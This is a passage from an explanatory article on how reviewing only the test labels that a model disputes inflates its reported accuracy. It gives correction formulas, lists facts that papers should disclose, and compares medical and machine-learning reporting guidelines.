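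If reviewers recheck only the patches where the model disagrees with the old label, they will change 30 of the 40 outdated labels to match the model. They won't see the other 10, where the model gives the same outdated answer as the label. The model is then counted as correct on all 40 patches instead of 30, which adds one point to its score.

The team should instead relabel the whole test set blind under the new rule. The FDA recommends that a newly constructed reference standard be independent of the new test's results, and ideally that experts define it before anyone collects a specimen. For a classifier, this means basing the new rule on training examples and writing it down in full before opening the test set. Bull and colleagues' rule about certificates that mention two strokes shows how specific such instructions can be.

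Relabelling everything takes a lot of work, but there are two ways to reduce it. If the rule can affect only patches with a cell at the edge, experts can relabel just those, provided that someone identifies them without using the model's predictions. Otherwise, the team can relabel a random sample and combine the new labels with the old ones through prediction-powered inference, using the old labels in place of model predictions.

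The team then has to rescore every earlier model on the new labels, since Cleanlab cautions against comparing models across different versions of a test set. Suppose the previous model followed the old rule on 35 of the 40 patches. Its score drops by 3 points under the new labels, although its predictions haven't changed. The new model is 25 patches ahead on these 40, but only because it learned a different rule. To find out whether the new model is better in other ways, the team can compare the two on the remaining 960 patches, or retrain the previous model under the new rule and test both on all 1,000.

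## What should a paper disclose, and how can a reader adjust its score?

A reader can't relabel the test set to check a reported accuracy of 89.0%. But with a few facts about the review, they can judge whether the figure is likely to be too high, and sometimes by how much. The team already knows these facts and can report them in a paragraph.

### Seven facts about a relabelled test set

1. When the team split the data, and whether it kept near-duplicate groups together.
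2. Whether any test items went through review, and whether a model later trained on the results.
3. How the team chose the items to review.
4. What the reviewers could see: the prediction, the existing label, both or neither.
5. How many test labels changed to match the model, and how many changed away from it.
6. How many cycles the team ran, and why it stopped.
7. The score of the same model on the original labels and on the revised ones.

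The fifth fact is easy to report and helps show which items the reviewers checked. If perfect reviewers relabelled all 1,000 items in the running example, 68 labels would change to match the model and 12 would change away from it. If the counts are instead 96 and 0, the reviewers probably never looked at the items where the model agreed with the original label.

The seventh fact matters most when the team has also retrained its model. Scoring the original and retrained models against both the original and revised labels gives four scores. The alfalfa team published all four for its transfer test, but the knee X-ray paper gives only two. A file with the original label, revised label and each model's prediction for every test item would let readers calculate any score they wanted.

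For the running example, with one review and an α of 0.2, the disclosure could look like this:

> We split the patches by patient before the first cycle and used no test patches for training. After the last training run, one pathologist reviewed the 206 test patches on which the model and the label disagreed, but not the other 794. She saw both the label and the prediction. She changed 96 labels, all to match the model. We reviewed the test set once. The final model scores 79.4% on the original labels and 89.0% on the revised ones.

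This review was badly designed, but the reader now knows enough to adjust the score.

### Adjusting a score after one disagreement-only review

The earlier formula for measured accuracy after a review can be rearranged to give the true accuracy:

*a* = (*R* − α) / (1 − α) − *c*

The reader takes *R* from the paper and tries plausible values for the wrong-acceptance rate α and the agreed error *c*. The table shows this for an *R* of 89.0%.

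| | *c* = 0% | *c* = 1% | *c* = 2% | *c* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 87.8% | 86.8% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 86.3% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 84.3% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 81.3% |

The true accuracy is therefore between about 81% and 89%. The published score is at the top of this range, and is correct only if the reviewer made no mistakes and the model shared none of the labellers' errors.

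The experiments on reviewers suggest that α can reach 0.5 on difficult cases, which would put the true accuracy at 78% or lower. But the model was right on every item where it agreed with the original label, except for the agreed errors, so its true accuracy is at least the original score minus *c*. With an original score of 79.4% and a reviewer who never rejects a correct prediction, α can be at most about 0.47.

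The agreed error is harder to guess because nobody has checked the agreements. It equals the share of wrong labels multiplied by the share of those errors that the model repeats. In Larson and Leach's document collection it was 2.4%. In the earlier example of a model that shared half of the label errors it was 4%, which the table doesn't cover.

The same reasoning applies to the colorectal slides, where the score rose from 91.0% to 93.4% after one review. If *c* is between 0% and 3%, the model's true accuracy on those slides is between 88.0% and 93.4%, assuming the pathologists rejected no correct predictions.

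### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the model stayed the same, that reviewers checked every disagreement once and nothing else, and that they never rejected a correct prediction. Breaking the last assumption changes the result only slightly. If the reviewer in the running example also rejects 10% of correct predictions, the score is 88.3% and the formula gives 84.2% instead of 85.0%.

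Repeated reviews matter more. After *n* independent reviews of an unchanged model, the reader needs a different version:

*a* = 1 − (1 − *R*) / (1 − α)ⁿ − *c*

In the running example, three reviews with an α of 0.2 raised the score to 92.9%. This version of the formula brings it back to about 85%, whereas the single-review formula gives 89.9%.

Neither version works for a retrained model scored on labels that reviewers revised using an older model's predictions. In the earlier example, a new model that had stopped making its predecessor's mistakes had a true accuracy of 89.0% but a measured accuracy of 85.0%. The formula would lower the measured score to about 80%, when it should be raised.

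The formula also can't correct for leakage, which raises the model's accuracy on the test items. It applies only to overall accuracy, because sensitivity and F1 depend on which classes the errors fall in. A reader would need separate counts for each class to adjust them.

Even when every assumption holds, the result is the accuracy on one test set, so the usual margin of error for new data still applies.

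### What existing rules cover

The most relevant rules are the FDA's nonbinding 2007 guidance for laboratory tests. The FDA recommends publishing the original table of results, with confidence intervals and with fractions such as 490/500 beside the percentages. It sees no statistical need to retest disagreements, but a laboratory that does so should list the outcomes in a separate table. For the 220 patients in the FDA's example, this table gives the reference standard's result for the nine disputed cases and "N/A" for the other 211, so readers can see that nobody checked those.

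The agency also wants laboratories to write "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" when the comparison method is fallible. Machine-learning papers could similarly report "agreement with the original labels" instead of "accuracy". Overall agreement isn't enough by itself. In another FDA example, two tests each agree with an older method on 96.5% of people, but one matches 67.8% of the older method's positive results and the other matches 97.6%.

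*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, published in 2023, follows the advice on separate reporting. The panel looks for the genetic material of 31 kinds of bacteria and yeast in joint fluid. The researchers compared it with culture on 1,544 samples and found a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 99.6%. They then investigated the discrepancies with further DNA tests:

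| | Cases | Panel confirmed | Comparison method confirmed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel negative, comparison positive | 20 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Panel positive, comparison negative | 79 | 76 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers published these results but did not use them to recalculate the panel's performance. If they had, its sensitivity would have risen to about 94%, and the share of its positive organism findings counted as correct would have risen from about 72% to 99%. Much of that improvement may be real, because culture often misses bacteria, for instance after a patient has taken antibiotics. But as in the chlamydia example, the follow-up tests could share the panel's weaknesses, and nobody checked the results on which the panel and culture agreed.

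Leakage has its own reporting rules. Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers with leakage in their survey of 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. They also checked the code of 12 studies that predict civil wars and found errors in four. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Those four studies were the only ones that reported complex models beating a simple statistical one, and the advantage almost disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

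Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", a form with 21 questions in which researchers argue three points: that the test set had no contact with training, that every input to the model is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population the paper makes claims about. The sheet covers how the team split the data and whether test items entered training. But none of the eight types of leakage they list involves changing test labels. A team could freeze its model, review only the test labels it disagrees with, and still make all three arguments truthfully. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance.

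Newer guidelines for medical AI cover labels in more detail. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers who annotated the data, how large the training and test sets were, and whether the people who set the reference labels could see the AI's results. Authors must also tabulate the AI's results against the reference labels. They could meet all these requirements using revised labels, without ever mentioning the original ones.

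Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, define testing as a "strictly unseen hold-out evaluation performed once", with no design choices based on the result. A test set that guides the next review cycle doesn't meet this definition. Authors who follow REFINE confirm that they used no test data to train models or adjust prompts, and explain how annotators settled disagreements. They also provide a version history of their prompts, but the checklist has no item for a version history of labels.

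| Fact | FDA guidance | Model info sheets | STARD-AI | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When and how the data was split | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Whether test items entered review | Yes | Only if this affected training | No | Only if this affected training |
| How the team chose items for review | Yes | No | No | No |
| What reviewers saw | Partly | No | Yes | Not for annotators |
| Labels changed in each direction | Yes, for disagreements | No | No | No |
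| Number of cycles and reason for stopping | No | No | No | No |
| Scores on both sets of labels | Original only | No | No | No |

The FDA's position differs from the last row of the list of seven facts, because the agency doesn't want laboratories to publish the revised figure at all. That is sensible for a company seeking approval of a test. But a machine-learning team may have good evidence that many original labels are wrong, and readers can learn from the revised score as long as the original appears beside it.

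Other guidelines have similar gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 guidance documents and found that 13 cover the reference standard or the annotation process. The requirements it describes mostly concern the original labelling, such as the annotators' training and how often they agreed.

Two tools for judging studies address the problem more directly. Under the scoring rules in *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for METRICS (METRICS-E3)*, a study of medical images loses credit if it applies its reference standard inconsistently, as happens when an expert reviews only the disagreements. With *Quadas-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of diagnostic studies now rate the risk of bias for each accuracy estimate instead of once for the whole study, so they could rate the original and revised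 scores in the same paper differently.

### Warning signs in a methods section

Most papers don't report all seven facts, so readers often have to rely on indirect signs. Each of these has a possible innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The team "cleaned the dataset" and reports one score | It cleaned only the training data |
| The relabelling seems to come before the split | The methods section doesn't follow the order of the work, or reviewers labelled everything blind |
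| Experts rechecked only the cases the model got "wrong" | They were analysing errors, and the score uses the original labels |
| Cycles stopped when accuracy reached a target | The target applied to validation data, and the final score comes from a separate test set |
| A larger share of labels changed in the test set than in the training set | Less careful annotators had labelled the test set |
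| The test set got smaller during the project | The team removed duplicates or unreadable images under a rule it had fixed in advance |
| The model agrees with the labels more often than experts agree with each other | The labels are majority votes, which are more consistent than one expert's opinion |
| The paper doesn't mention what reviewers saw | They worked blind, and the authors left it out |

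A paper that drops items from its test set deserves a closer look. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The FDA suggests calculating performance twice when some test results are unclear, counting them all as positive and then all as negative. Readers can do something similar with a classifier by counting every excluded item as wrong and then as right. The alfalfa team's 74.8% accuracy covered only 608 of its 881 images. Counting the other 273 this way gives a range of 52% to 83%.

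Failure to report blinding is so common that it tells a reader little about any one paper. *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer* reviewed 21 studies, and 12 didn't specify whether annotators worked blind. Following a checklist closely doesn't guarantee thorough testing, either. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI that looks for disease around dental implants, the studies met an average of 73% of the items on a widely used imaging checklist, but none had tested its model on outside data.

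A reader who is unsure can ask the authors for the final model's score on the original test labels. If they kept the old label file, calculating this takes a few minutes and no new expert time.
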